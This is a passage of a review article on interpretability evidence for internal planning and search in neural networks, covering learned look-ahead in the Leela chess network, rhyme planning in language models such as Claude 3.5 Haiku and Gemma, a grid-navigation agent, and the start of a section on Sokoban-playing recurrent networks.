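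These results are strong on the first two measurements but weaker on the link to difficulty. The puzzles that the first model never solved did not have higher difficulty ratings than the others, and their median was slightly lower. All the puzzles came from one list of especially hard Sudokus, so the ratings may vary too little to reveal a relation. The time a TRM needs may also depend more on whether it happens to start near a misleading answer than on how much work the puzzle requires.

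### Depth in language models

A language model runs the same number of layers for each token it produces, but it can use more or fewer of them to work out an answer. If it searches within those layers, it should use more of them on harder problems. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025), Róbert Csordás and colleagues intervened on the layers of pretrained models to test which later computations depend on earlier ones. They found that the depth of processing did not change with the complexity of the input, and that layers in the second half of the network did not build on intermediate results from earlier layers. When they compared models with different numbers of layers, layers at the same relative position matched best, as though the deeper model spread the same computation over more layers.

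In *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025) reached a similar conclusion for Qwen-2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Larger models used more layers, but about the same fraction of those available, and no model used more layers for harder problems. Training a model to reason at length in text didn't increase the number of layers it used either. They concluded that its better reasoning comes from the longer text, not from deeper computation for each word.

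That explanation limits what the layer test can show about language models. A model that writes out its reasoning can try possibilities one after another over many forward passes, so the amount of text can grow with difficulty while the number of useful layers stays the same. The negative results are evidence only against search within a single forward pass on the problems tested.

Later results are more mixed. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-2 and Pythia models of various sizes on a relational reasoning task. When the training was constrained to preserve general language ability, the models did not reach a plausible answer earlier on easier problems. With fewer constraints, they did, and they used more layers overall to combine information. Transformers can learn to use depth adaptively, though ordinary training on text seems to encourage it only weakly.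 A model could also use depth adaptively without searching, because a longer chain of relations takes more steps to follow even when there is only one chain.

### What a fixed number of layers allows

A fixed-depth network can search by working on many possibilities at once. Neyman gave the example of finding the number k below n^0.7 for which k² leaves the largest remainder when divided by n. If n is 2³⁰, a program that checks the candidates in turn needs about two million steps. A network could in principle evaluate all of them together and then find the best by pairwise elimination in 21 rounds, but it would need units for every candidate, so the number of units grows exponentially with the number of digits in n.

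Finding a route can also be done in parallel. *understanding mesa optimization using toy models* suggests, as a hypothesis, that transformers trained on mazes might discard dead ends in early layers and extend several paths at once. Extending a path by one road per layer requires at least as many layers as the route has roads, or half as many if the search starts from both ends. Another method is much faster. Let Rₖ(i, j) be 1 if town j can be reached from town i in at most k roads, and 0 otherwise. Then

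R₂ₖ(i, j) = 1 if some town w has Rₖ(i, w) = 1 and Rₖ(w, j) = 1.

Each round of merging paths doubles the distance covered, so six rounds are enough for a route of 64 roads. This method needs a table of every pair of towns, which has a million entries for a map of 1,000 towns. Some transformers trained on graphs merge paths in a similar way.

The two methods should give very different results on the layer test. Lengthening the route from 8 roads to 64 adds 56 layers for a network that extends paths one road at a time from one end, but only three rounds for one that merges paths. An experimenter who expected computation to grow in proportion to distance could easily miss merging. Accuracy also helps tell the methods apart, because each should work up to some maximum distance and then fail. With twelve layers and one operation per layer, that maximum is 12 roads when extending from one end,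 24 from both ends, and 4,096 when merging, if the network is wide enough.

### Growth without search, and search without growth

Growing computation rules out a cached policy, a goal-conditioned policy or successor features that produce an answer in a fixed number of operations, but not repeated procedures other than search. The parity task that Bansal and colleagues used takes more steps on longer strings, although it has no goal to reach and requires no plan. Numerical refinement can also take more steps on some inputs. For example, one can find the square root of a by starting at x = 1 and repeatedly replacing x by (x + a/x)/2. This gets within 0.01 of the answer after two steps for a = 2 and nine steps for a = 10,000, without generating alternatives to compare.

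Error correction can also take longer when there is more to correct. Bansal and colleagues flipped one bit of the input after their parity network had solved a 48-bit string. The network recovered, but took longer when the flipped bit was near the beginning, where it affects more of the output. An experimenter who saw only the recovery times might mistake this updating of an existing solution for planning a new one.

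A search can fail the difficulty test if it always runs for the maximum number of steps. *Probabilistic Tiny Recursive Model* (2026) notes that TRM has a component that learns when to stop, but ignores it when solving new puzzles and always runs the maximum number of steps. It therefore does as much computation on an easy Sudoku as on a hard one. Decoding the answer after every step avoids this problem. So does stopping the network early, since it should then fail on the hardest problems first. Neither method works for a network that scores every candidate in parallel and chooses among them at the end. If it considers every possible ten-road route at once, the answer may appear at the same layer on every map, and only evidence about the candidates themselves could reveal the search.

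## Decoding future moves from chess networks

Experimenters have looked for evidence about the candidates themselves by reading future states or moves from the activations. Much of this work uses chess.

Decoding a future move, like decoding the later towns of a route, shows only that the move is present in the activations, not that the network uses it or compares it with alternatives. Suppose White can move a knight to g6, where a black pawn has to capture it, and then give checkmate by moving a rook to h4. If a probe decodes "rook to h4" before White has moved, the rook move is present in the activations. To show that the network uses this information, an experimenter has to disrupt it and see the knight move become less likely. To show that the network compares alternatives, the experimenter would need to find the follow-ups to at least two first moves and show that they affect which first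 move the network chooses.

### Choosing positions that need look-ahead

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur et al., 2024) tests for both the presence and the use of look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero, one of the strongest chess programs. Leela normally combines a neural network with a hand-written tree search, but the experiments used only the network, which takes a position and gives a probability for every legal move in a single forward pass. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters, trained to predict the moves that an earlier Leela had chosen with tree search.

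The network has separate activations for each of the 64 squares. It scores a move using only the final activations on the piece's starting square and the square where it lands, called the target. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network also stores information about future moves on the squares those moves involve.

They started with 900,000 puzzles from the chess website Lichess, each with a single winning move and a known best line. They counted each player's turn as one move, so the player to move makes the first and third moves of a line and the opponent makes the second. They discarded every puzzle in which a much weaker Leela network, with 390,000 parameters, gave any of the player's correct moves a probability above 10%. The full network had to give each of those moves at least 50%. The weak network also had to give at least 50% to the opponent's reply, because a predictable reply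 leaves only one third move to look for. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

This selection favours sacrifices. In 83% of the remaining puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the square the player has just moved to, compared with 47% before the filtering. The main effects were weaker in the other 17%. Puzzles that pass the filter also may not require look-ahead, since a network with 109 million parameters can hold many heuristics that the weak network is too small to hold.

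Activation patching requires a second, "corrupted" position for each puzzle, which should look almost the same but have a different best move. The researchers generated a few hundred candidates per puzzle by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving one other piece. They kept those that cut the full network's probability for the original move to below 10% while hardly affecting the weak network's. They dropped any that made the position much better for the player, since these often offered something like a free queen. From the rest, they picked the one that changed the weak network's output least. Such a change should mostly leave a shallow heuristic's output the same but affect the result of look-ahead.

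### Disturbing the third move

The researchers copied the activations of one square at one layer from the corrupted run into the original run. They measured the effect in log odds, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the correct first move. In the knight sacrifice, the corrupted position differed from the original at h6, and in early layers patching h6 had the largest effect. In middle layers the largest effect came from h4, where the rook would land two moves later, and in late layers from g6, the knight's target.

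The same pattern held across the puzzles. At layer 10, patching the third move's target square lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Among the 61 squares other than the corrupted square and the first and third moves' targets, the most influential square in each puzzle lowered the log odds by an average of 0.55, which would reduce 50% to only 37%. This gap is hard to explain unless the network uses information about the future move.

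Jenner and colleagues also found a route by which this information reaches the first move. Attention heads move information between squares, and one head in layer 12, L12H12, mattered far more than any other. In 29.8% of puzzles, the strongest of its 4,096 links ran from the third move's target square to the first move's target square, which they describe as moving information "backward in time". Setting only the link between these two squares to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in more than 10% of puzzles, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. Setting the other 4,095 links to zero together had a much smaller effect. But in puzzles where the opponent replies on a different square, the other links mattered more, so the head may have another function there.

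Other heads connect squares that a particular piece could move between. The researchers identified 22 such heads for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks, out of 360. If the third move is a rook move, the rook heads might compute what the rook would attack from its new square. To test this, the researchers took puzzles with lines longer than three moves and blocked information from leaving the third move's target through the heads for that piece. They left the link to the piece's starting square intact, so the network could still represent the move. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles, while blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. This suggests that the network computes some consequences of a future move, as a transition model would.

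### Reading the third move with a probe

To see whether the third move itself was readable, Jenner and colleagues trained a probe on 70% of the puzzles and tested it on the rest. The probe receives the first move's target square t and scores every square y as the third move's possible target:

score(y) = (U h_y) · (V h_t) + c.

Here h_y and h_t are the activations on the two squares, c is a learned constant, and the learned matrices U and V each reduce 768 activations to 32 numbers. A similar probe then predicts where the piece will come from. After layer 12, the target-square probe was 92% accurate, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights.

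The gap shows that the probe isn't solving the puzzles by itself, but it could come from look-ahead or from other chess knowledge, such as familiarity with this kind of sacrifice. The 92% figure covers only puzzles that the network solves and where the opponent's reply is predictable.

In *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, a podcast interview by Daniel Filan, Jenner said that the probe result alone would be suggestive but hard to interpret. The interventions provide stronger evidence, though they are less clearly about look-ahead. Subtracting the probe's direction from the activations often harmed the network's play, but random changes did similar harm. The researchers had not shown that adding a direction found by the probe could make the network choose a different move. The evidence that the network represents future moves therefore comes from different experiments than the evidence that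 it uses them.

Jenner also said that the team had hoped to find a clear search tree but settled for something broader. The network might start from an attractive checkmate and look for a move that prepares it, or it might consider several first moves and judge each by its follow-ups. Their experiments did not distinguish between these possibilities.

### Longer lines and alternative lines

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the experiments to the fifth and seventh moves, which are the player's third and fourth. Probe accuracy fell for more distant moves, and for the seventh it was only slightly better than for a random network. Patching the fifth move's target had a strong effect in some kinds of line and almost none in others. Patching the seventh move's target usually had a small effect, and Cruz concluded that this move is near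 the limit of the network's look-ahead.

L12H12 also carried information back from these later moves. It responded most when the opponent captured on the square the player had just moved to, whether this happened early or late in the line. The network therefore seems to reuse one mechanism at several depths. But L12H12 was more important in lines that end in checkmate, while another head, L12H17, was more important in lines that don't. A probe could also read the opponent's moves, although patching the squares of those moves had no significant direct effect. Cruz could not determine whether these results reflected planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

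Cruz also tested for alternative lines, using puzzles in which the network gave each of two first moves at least 30% probability and was confident about how each line would continue. Only about 600 of 4 million Lichess puzzles met all the conditions, and the groups in the main analysis contained 36 to 111 puzzles each. Patching the third move's target in one line often made the first move of the other line more likely.

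Patching that lowers one move's probability could raise another's without any comparison inside the network, because the probabilities must add up to 1. Suppose moves A and B each have a probability of 45%, and all other moves share 10%. If patching cuts B's weight to a quarter, A's probability rises to 68%, even if nothing in the computation of A has changed. A network that scores moves by heuristics makes the same final comparison. Cruz's result is informative because the score of a first move seems to depend on the square where that move's own follow-up would land, for two candidates at once. L12H12 also seemed to treat the two lines separately.

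Jenner told Filan about a similar, unpublished check that the team had tried on a few puzzles. In each puzzle, two first moves started a checkmate sequence. When the researchers disturbed one of these moves, the network still evaluated the position as winning, but when they disturbed both, the evaluation dropped. This is what we would expect if the evaluation were based on the best available line, but a few hand-picked puzzles are weak evidence.

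Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, approximated the layers of BT4, a newer Leela network, with a large set of features, few of which are active at once. They ablated features to see which ones affected each move, then compared the 100 most influential features for each of the two most probable moves in a position. On average the two sets shared about 13 features, while two random sets would share fewer than one. When the network strongly favoured one move, the two sets shared only about three. Ablating a feature also affected later features for the same move much more than those for the other move.

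The network thus appears to compute its candidate moves side by side and compare them mainly at the end. A parallel search could work like this, but so could a set of heuristics, since a rule about moving the queen would depend on different features from a rule about pushing a pawn.

### The preferred move at each layer

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) studied the network that Jenner and colleagues had used. To find the move it would choose if it stopped after a given layer, they set the contributions of all later layers to zero and applied the network's own output stage. In a tournament between the resulting players, the one that stopped after layer 5 had an Elo rating of 993. The rating rose only to 1,082 after layer 10, then to 1,356 after layer 12, 1,670 after layer 13 and 2,268 for the full network.

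The top-ranked move often changed completely across layers. Up to the middle layers, the ranking of moves barely correlated with the final ranking. In one puzzle, captures ranked highest in the early layers, checks at layer 9, and a quiet rook move at layer 12. The winning knight sacrifice ranked first only in the final output. The researchers describe these stages as recognisable chess heuristics of increasing complexity.

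They also found puzzles whose solution appears in a middle layer and then disappears, which they call forgotten puzzles. Using nearly the same filter as Jenner and colleagues, they obtained 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 solved ones. In one forgotten puzzle, the probability of a winning rook sacrifice was 88% at layer 10 but 12% in the output. The network still seemed to use look-ahead in these puzzles. Probes decoded the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles, and cutting the L12H12 link again lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in more than 10% of cases.

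The researchers conclude that look-ahead finds the right move and a learned preference for safe play then overrides it. Steering the network at layer 13 to give less weight to the opponent's threats recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, which is good evidence for the override. It is less clear that look-ahead found all these solutions. Early and middle layers tend to favour aggressive moves, and about three quarters of the forgotten solutions are checks, so the middle layers could have favoured the right move without looking ahead. The rook sacrifice already had 72% probability at layer 4, well before the layers in which Jenner and colleagues saw information moving back from the third move.

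Leela also estimates the chance of winning from any position. When Sandmann and colleagues applied this estimate one move later, it favoured the correct move over the one the network had chosen in 97.0% of forgotten puzzles. A one-move search using these estimates would therefore almost always have preferred the correct move. Lin and colleagues found a position in which BT4 missed even an immediate checkmate, giving the winning queen move a probability of 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. When they removed one of the player's own pawns, which played no part in the checkmate, the probability of the winning move rose to 91.7%. A reliable search would find the checkmate with or without that pawn. These failures don't rule out a partial search, but they show that the results of any such search don't always determine the move.

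### A decoder for whole positions

Other researchers tried to decode the complete states a network plans through. They assumed that a network stores an imagined state in the same format as the real state it receives. If so, a decoder that can reconstruct the real state from early activations should also reconstruct imagined states from later ones.

The researchers first tried this on the Game of Life, in which the cells of a grid live or die at each step according to simple rules. A recurrent network learned to predict how many cells would be alive after two to four steps. The researchers trained the decoder to reconstruct the starting grid and to produce realistic-looking grids from other activations, without showing it which later grids to produce. When they applied it to the network's intermediate activations, the average correlation between the decoded and true grids ranged from 0.73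 to 0.93 across seven set-ups. The network had no choices to make, so the experiment tested whether the decoder could recover a simulation, not whether it could detect planning.

They then applied the method to a trained chess network of the AlphaZero type. The decoder learned to recover the current position from the first layer and the position after the chosen move from the last shared layer. From the layers in between, it mostly produced boards like the current one with pieces added or missing, apparently at random. It showed legal queen moves inconsistently. The researchers accepted that either the network wasn't searching or their method had failed to detect the search.

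The null result is weak evidence because the method can detect a plan only if the network represents predicted boards in the same format as real ones. The Game of Life network had also learned to count the cells in the starting grid, which encouraged it to use one format for real and predicted grids. Nothing similar encouraged the chess network to do so. It could represent a plan as only the changes a move makes, or as broader ideas such as an attack on the king, and the decoder would miss both. If it considered several lines at once, the decoder might blend them into one meaningless board. Format also mattered in Leela, where Jenner and colleagues found information about a future move on particular squares but needed a specially designed probe to read it.

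The researchers never tested the method on a chess network already known to look ahead, so its error rates are unknown. If, hypothetically, it found nothing in 90% of chess networks that search and 98% of those that don't, a null result would multiply the odds of search by only 0.92. Running the method on Leela, in puzzles where patching has a large effect, would be a useful check.

### What the chess evidence supports

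In the selected puzzles, Leela represents specific future moves and often uses them to choose its present move. Heuristics that consider only the current position can't easily explain the patching results. Learned combinations could explain more of them, if the network recognises a type of sacrifice and retrieves its follow-up. L12H12 does the same job at several depths, which makes this explanation less likely but does not rule it out. Short look-ahead guided by stored evaluations fits the results at least as well as a full search. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), a study of planning in a Sokoban-playing network, notes that the chess work has identified particular mechanisms but not the network's whole algorithm.

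None of these experiments tests retargetability, because Leela always plays to win. Its input describes the position and includes no goal that an experimenter could change. The steering by Sandmann and colleagues shifted the balance between caution and attack, but the network still played to win. The differences that Cruz found between lines with and without checkmate may mean that the goal is partly built into the look-ahead, in which case the mechanism might not work for another goal. An experimenter could train a chess network that receives its goal as an input, such as winning, forcing a draw or losing on purpose, and leave some goals out of training. If the network then played well for a held-out goal, and the same heads carried information back from its future moves, the look-ahead would be at least partly retargetable.

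## Decoding plans from language models

Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, but some texts, most clearly rhymes, need preparation well before the last word. Researchers can often decode later tokens from activations at earlier positions, but this can happen for two different reasons.

*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two explanations, pre-caching and breadcrumbs, for why a model's activations can contain information useful for predicting later tokens. In pre-caching, the model computes something for use at a later position, even though it doesn't help at the current one. With breadcrumbs, the model computes only what helps it predict the next token, and the result also happens to be useful later. For example, a model partway through a sentence about a trial uses the topic to predict the next word,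 and the same information helps it predict "judge" ten words later.

Pre-caching can arise because attention at later positions reads the activations of earlier ones. An error in predicting the tenth word therefore also adjusts the computation at the first nine. Wu and colleagues blocked these adjustments, so that training improved each position's computation only for its own prediction. They called this myopic training, and measured pre-caching by

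myopia gap = loss of the best myopic model − loss of the best unrestricted model.

They first built a task that rewards preparation. The input is a series of random numbers, and the correct output at each position is usually the current number x, but with probability p it is the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers. A two-layer transformer can do well by computing each sine as the number arrives and adding up the stored results when the sum is needed. At p = 0.3, ordinary training reached an error of 0.003, against 1.03 for myopic training and 1.26 for a model that always outputs zero. At p = 0.01, about 90% of the sines are never needed, yet ordinary training still reached 0.096, against 1.10. Transformers can therefore learn to prepare even for rare needs, but this pre-caching is not in itself planning, because the task has no goal and no choices.

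On natural language, the myopia gap was small for GPT-2, which favours the breadcrumbs hypothesis. The gap was larger for Pythia 2.8B, a bigger model. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) also favours breadcrumbs. In that study, linear maps predicted tokens up to five positions ahead from the activations of Google's Gemma 2, and they relied less on pre-cached features than on features that directly helped predict the next token.

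Averages over ordinary text could miss planning that happens only when a text requires it. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) found that on ordinary text, probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies. In rhyming couplets, where the rhyme came on average eight tokens after the line break, probes at the line break predicted the rhyme far better than the probes on ordinary text predicted their tokens.

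### The rhyme experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku

The best-known evidence of planning in a language model comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, by breaking its activations into features that people can often interpret, such as one for the word "rabbit". They asked the model to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

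Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model ended the line with other rhymes much more often, and the words before the rhyme changed too, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". When they injected a feature for "green", which neither rhymes nor fits the subject, the model could end the line with "green".

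The experiment combines a decoding test with a goal edit. The change to the earlier words matters most, because a model that only swapped the last word would have written "starving habit". A goal-conditioned policy could still produce this result by choosing each next word to suit both the text so far and an intended last word, without comparing whole lines.

In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) pointed out that the evidence consists of a few persuasive examples from a model whose weights are not public, so outsiders cannot repeat the experiment. That year, several groups ran related tests on open models.

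### Planning forwards and backwards

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set two conditions for planning. The model must have a representation of a later word that causes it to write that word (forward planning), and the same representation must cause it to write earlier words that lead up to the later one (backward planning). A successful probe establishes neither condition. It could predict the future output of a model that only ever writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, although that model has nothing to plan. A model may also represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "The capital of Texas", but this is backward planning only if the representation helps to produce the word "is", which the model could easily write without knowing the answer.

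One study tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The next word should be "an", because the word after it is "accountant". The two smallest models always chose the more common "a". The 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it, and it had active features for "accountant" before it wrote the article. Setting these features to zero made the model worse at choosing "an". When a model wrongly chose "a", multiplying the features by five often corrected the error, even in models with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

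The "accountant" features might have raised the probability of "an" directly. To check, Hanna and Ameisen changed them while holding the model's other features fixed. The effect on "an" was much weaker, so it seems to pass through other features that represent the choice of article. This is good evidence that the model looks ahead by one word, but such look-ahead does not require a second candidate, since a model that only ever represented "accountant" would behave the same way.

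Couplets gave a different result. The 14-billion-parameter model produced an exact rhyme about 60% of the time. At the end of the first line, Hanna and Ameisen weakened the features for the original rhyme sound and strengthened those for another. The larger models then switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is forward planning. To test for backward planning, they removed the last word from lines written with and without this steering and had the still-steered model complete them. It produced the new rhyme about equally often in both cases, so the words written under steering did not make that rhyme more likely.

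The circuits in the larger models suggest why. A model typically begins the second line with little planning. Near the end, features that mark the approaching end of a line direct attention back to the end of the first line. The model retrieves the rhyme sound from there and then looks for a matching word. In a few couplets, a feature for a specific word such as "night" was active slightly earlier. Steering with such features could produce a whole phrase like "in the night", but this kind of planning covers only a few words.

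### Where a model keeps the rhyme

Ma and Rui distinguished two claims that are easy to confuse when interpreting a probe. A position holds a planning-compatible representation if a probe there predicts the rhyme much better than probes elsewhere do. It is a causally active planning site if replacing its activations with those from a couplet that has a different rhyme redirects the output towards that rhyme. In one example, the first line ends in "fright" in one run and "fear" in the other. A successful patch from the "fear" run makes the "fright" run end its second line with a word like "appear".

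Probes found a rhyme signal at the line break in the larger Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models, and the signal grew with model size. In Gemma 3, the line-break probe's lead over a probe at the next token rose from 0.11 in the 1-billion-parameter model to 0.38 in the 27-billion-parameter model. Patching gave a much narrower result. The table shows how often completions switched to the other rhyme when Ma and Rui patched every layer at a single position.

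| Model | Patched at the rhyme word | Patched at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |

Of the 14 models tested, only Gemma 3 27B used the line break to any great extent. The others seem to use the rhyme word itself while writing the second line. In layer-by-layer patching of Gemma 3 27B, replacing the activations at the rhyme word worked in the early layers but lost most of its effect around layer 30, while replacing those at the line break became effective, with a peak rate of 0.63 at layer 33. This peak estimate comes from only five pairs of prompts with 20 samples each, and its 95% interval is 0.48 to 0.78.

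Ma and Rui traced the handover to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30, which copy information from the rhyme word to the line break. Patching only what these five heads copied from the rhyme word gave a rate of 57%, or 90% of the peak. Patching any single head had no measurable effect, and patching the top three together had almost none, so testing the heads one by one would have missed the mechanism.

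Since the heads copy from the rhyme word, the line break may hold just the required sound, not a chosen last word. Maar and colleagues found some support for this. Their steering vector was

v = 1.5 × (mean activations for the target rhyme − mean activations for the original rhyme),

which they added at a single position. Steering at the line break worked well in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B but not in Llama 3.1 8B, or in any other model of the 23 they tested. In Gemma 2 9B, a feature for words rhyming with "night" was active at the line break after the first line and inactive after the second, when no further rhyme was due. Its counterpart in Llama showed no such activity at the line break. But when they tried to steer towards one of two words with the same sound, "light" or "night", they could change a word's probability by at most 20% in Gemma 2 9B and 50% in Gemma 3 27B. A required sound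 restricts how the line may end, but it leaves the whole line still to be found.

Steering at the last word of the first line worked in every model. That result is harder to interpret, because changing the activations of a word in the prompt has much the same effect as changing the prompt, and any model that can rhyme would respond to that.

Maar and colleagues therefore also looked at the words in between. They deleted the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second, then asked the model to complete what was left. If the model had built its line towards a rhyme, it should tend to choose a word with that sound even without the first line. All 23 models did so more often than chance, and they completed lines written under steering with the new rhyme about as often as they completed ordinary lines with the original one. Maar and colleagues took this as evidence of backward planning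 in models as small as 1 billion parameters.

This conflicts with Hanna and Ameisen's couplet result, which included Qwen models that Maar and colleagues also tested. The difference may lie in the tests. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line in the prompt and continued to steer while the model chose its last word, which may have outweighed any help from the words in between. Maar and colleagues' test avoids both problems, but a model could pass it without planning. If the model ended the line as soon as a rhyming word happened to fit, the words just before the end would still favour the rhyme more than chance.

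A further experiment on Gemma 3 27B rules out one such shortcut more directly. The model read that there were 7 keys and 4 were lost, and had to continue "Now there" with "are 3". Steering at the question mark towards the answer "1" made it write "is" in 93% of samples and "1" in 58%. When Maar and colleagues instead added "is" to the prompt, the model never answered "1". The steering must therefore have changed something about the number itself, not only the verb. However, this prompt was one of the most responsive to steering. Across the test questions, steering moved the number to its target in at most 9% of cases.

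### Whether planning grows with scale

Four of these studies compared models of different sizes, and each found that some measure of preparation or planning rises with size, though the measure differs between studies. Wu and colleagues saw more pre-caching in larger models, and Hanna and Ameisen found that forward planning improves before backward planning as models grow. In Maar and colleagues' tests, larger models and models trained to follow instructions scored higher. But the use of the line break depends on more than size, since Gemma 2 9B uses it and the larger Llama 3.1 70B doesn't.

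Hanna and Ameisen suggested that ordinary training puts little pressure on models to plan. During training, a model predicts each word from the real text before it, so if it would have written "a" before "accountant", it still gets the correct "an" as input for the next word, and the mistake adds very little to its loss. Reinforcement learning, in which the model continues from its own words, might create more pressure to plan. If so, results on models trained mainly to predict text may underestimate planning in models trained heavily on long tasks. The open models in these experiments are also much smaller and weaker than the leading systems of 2026.

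### A language model on a grid

A rhyme is a fairly loose goal. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave a language model a goal that can be scored exactly. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, received a grid as text, with symbols for walls, open squares, its own position and the goal. At each turn, it reasoned briefly in writing, chose one step and received the updated grid.

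The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares and from fully open to mazes without loops. The share of moves that lay on a shortest path fell from 97% on the smallest grids to 79% on the largest, and from 100% on open grids to 67% in mazes. Reflecting or rotating the grids, or swapping start and goal, made no significant difference, which is evidence against memorised layouts and a preference for particular directions. Both a limited search and a set of heuristics would do worse on harder grids, so these results do not distinguish between them.

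In other variations, the model's behaviour looked more like heuristics. When it needed a key to open a door, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards the key. In grids with part of the map hidden until the model came near, it backtracked needlessly and walked towards dead ends it had already seen. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a stronger model, made the same mistakes. Its written reasoning focused on the current position and neglected earlier moves, whereas a search over a remembered map would have ruled out the dead ends.

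Arghal and colleagues trained probes to identify the contents of each square from the model's activations at the end of the prompt. A small neural network classified about 70% of squares correctly, while a linear probe classified only 39% correctly on 11 × 11 grids. The decoded maps placed the agent and the goal roughly correctly but were poor on walls. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on the decoded map. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 58% were right on the decoded map, which the researchers took as a sign that many errors came from an inaccurate representation of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

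The evidence for that reading is mixed. The real grid predicted the model's moves slightly better than the decoded one, at about 87% averaged over grid sizes. The decoded maps did better than the real grid when the researchers allowed several candidate positions for the agent and the goal, but extra positions also make it easier for a move to count as optimal.

Arghal and colleagues then trained a decoder to predict up to ten future moves at once from the same kind of activations, so that it could not base later predictions on earlier ones. Before the model had reasoned, the decoder predicted the first move correctly 41.5% of the time and the first five moves 7.3% of the time. After reasoning, it predicted the first move correctly 66.5% of the time but did worse on sequences of five or more moves. They suggested that reasoning shifts what the activations encode from the wider route to the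 next step.

Random guessing among four directions is a weak baseline. It would get five moves right only 0.1% of the time, but moves in a grid often repeat. If each move repeated the last one 65% of the time, a decoder that predicted the first move correctly 41.5% of the time and used that prediction for every move would get five in a row right 7.4% of the time. The maps also show that activations contain the rough positions of the agent and the goal, from which a decoder could infer a direction. Since the model receives a new prompt for every step, it chooses each of the ten moves separately and need not have decided them in advance.

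The interventions did not locate a plan. Arghal and colleagues copied in activations from a run in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Patching three layers one at a time changed none of 456 moves. Patching all layers at once could change the move, either at the tokens describing the grid or at the token just before the answer. But patching the grid tokens is almost the same as giving the model a different grid, and patching the token before the answer may only copy a decision the model has already made.

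### One intended word or several candidates

A search needs alternatives and a way to rank them by their outcomes. Most experiments on language models concern a single intended outcome, such as the word "accountant" or a rhyme sound. The grid decoder also produces only one sequence of moves per state.

Two results involve more than one candidate. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active together, and when Lindsey and colleagues suppressed "rabbit", the model could use "habit" instead. *Internal Planning in Language Models* reports that models solving path-finding and other tasks preserve information about correct continuations they do not use, and that how far ahead they plan depends on the task.

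Representing several candidates is less demanding than ranking them. A language model has to give a probability to every possible next token, so if two first steps on a map are equally good, an accurate model must represent both, even if it never computes what follows from either. Information about the unused step could then be a by-product of prediction, like a breadcrumb. Likewise, the features for "rabbit" and "habit" could both be active because each word rhymes with "grab it", and the model could write whichever word has the stronger feature.

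The chess experiments suggest a stricter test. If a model ranks last words by the lines that lead to them, its activations at the line break should contain information about each of those lines. Disrupting the representation of the lead-up to "rabbit", while leaving the word's own features alone, should then make the model choose "habit" before it starts the line. In the Qwen couplets, there was probably little to disrupt, since the models began their second lines with hardly any planning. Haiku would be a better subject because it adjusted its earlier words to suit the ending.

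## The Sokoban network, examined with several tests

Researchers have run one or two kinds of test on most of the networks described so far, but many more on one small network design that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. They have given it extra time, decoded its plans, edited them, and worked out from its weights how the plans form.

### The game and the network

In Sokoban, the player walks around a grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull a box, so a box in a corner stays there, and one careless push can make a level unsolvable. Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, and no known method solves every large level quickly. The levels in these studies are 10 × 10 squares, including a wall around the edge, and have four boxes and four targets.

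Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, asked whether a network with no built-in model of its environment and no built-in planner could learn to behave like a planner. Their best network has three layers and runs them three times per move, which makes nine layers of computation in sequence. Each layer has 32 channels, and each channel holds one number for every square of the grid. These numbers carry over between runs and between moves, and every layer receives the picture of the level again on every run. The network has about 1.29 million weights, roughly a hundredth as many as the smallest GPT-2.

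Two teams trained their own copies of the network. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained theirs with reinforcement learning on 900,000 levels. The reward was 10 for finishing a level and 1 for putting a box on a target, with penalties of 1 for moving a box off a target and 0.1 for each step. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained theirs in a similar way. The teams shared one researcher, so their results are not fully independent.

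### Time to think

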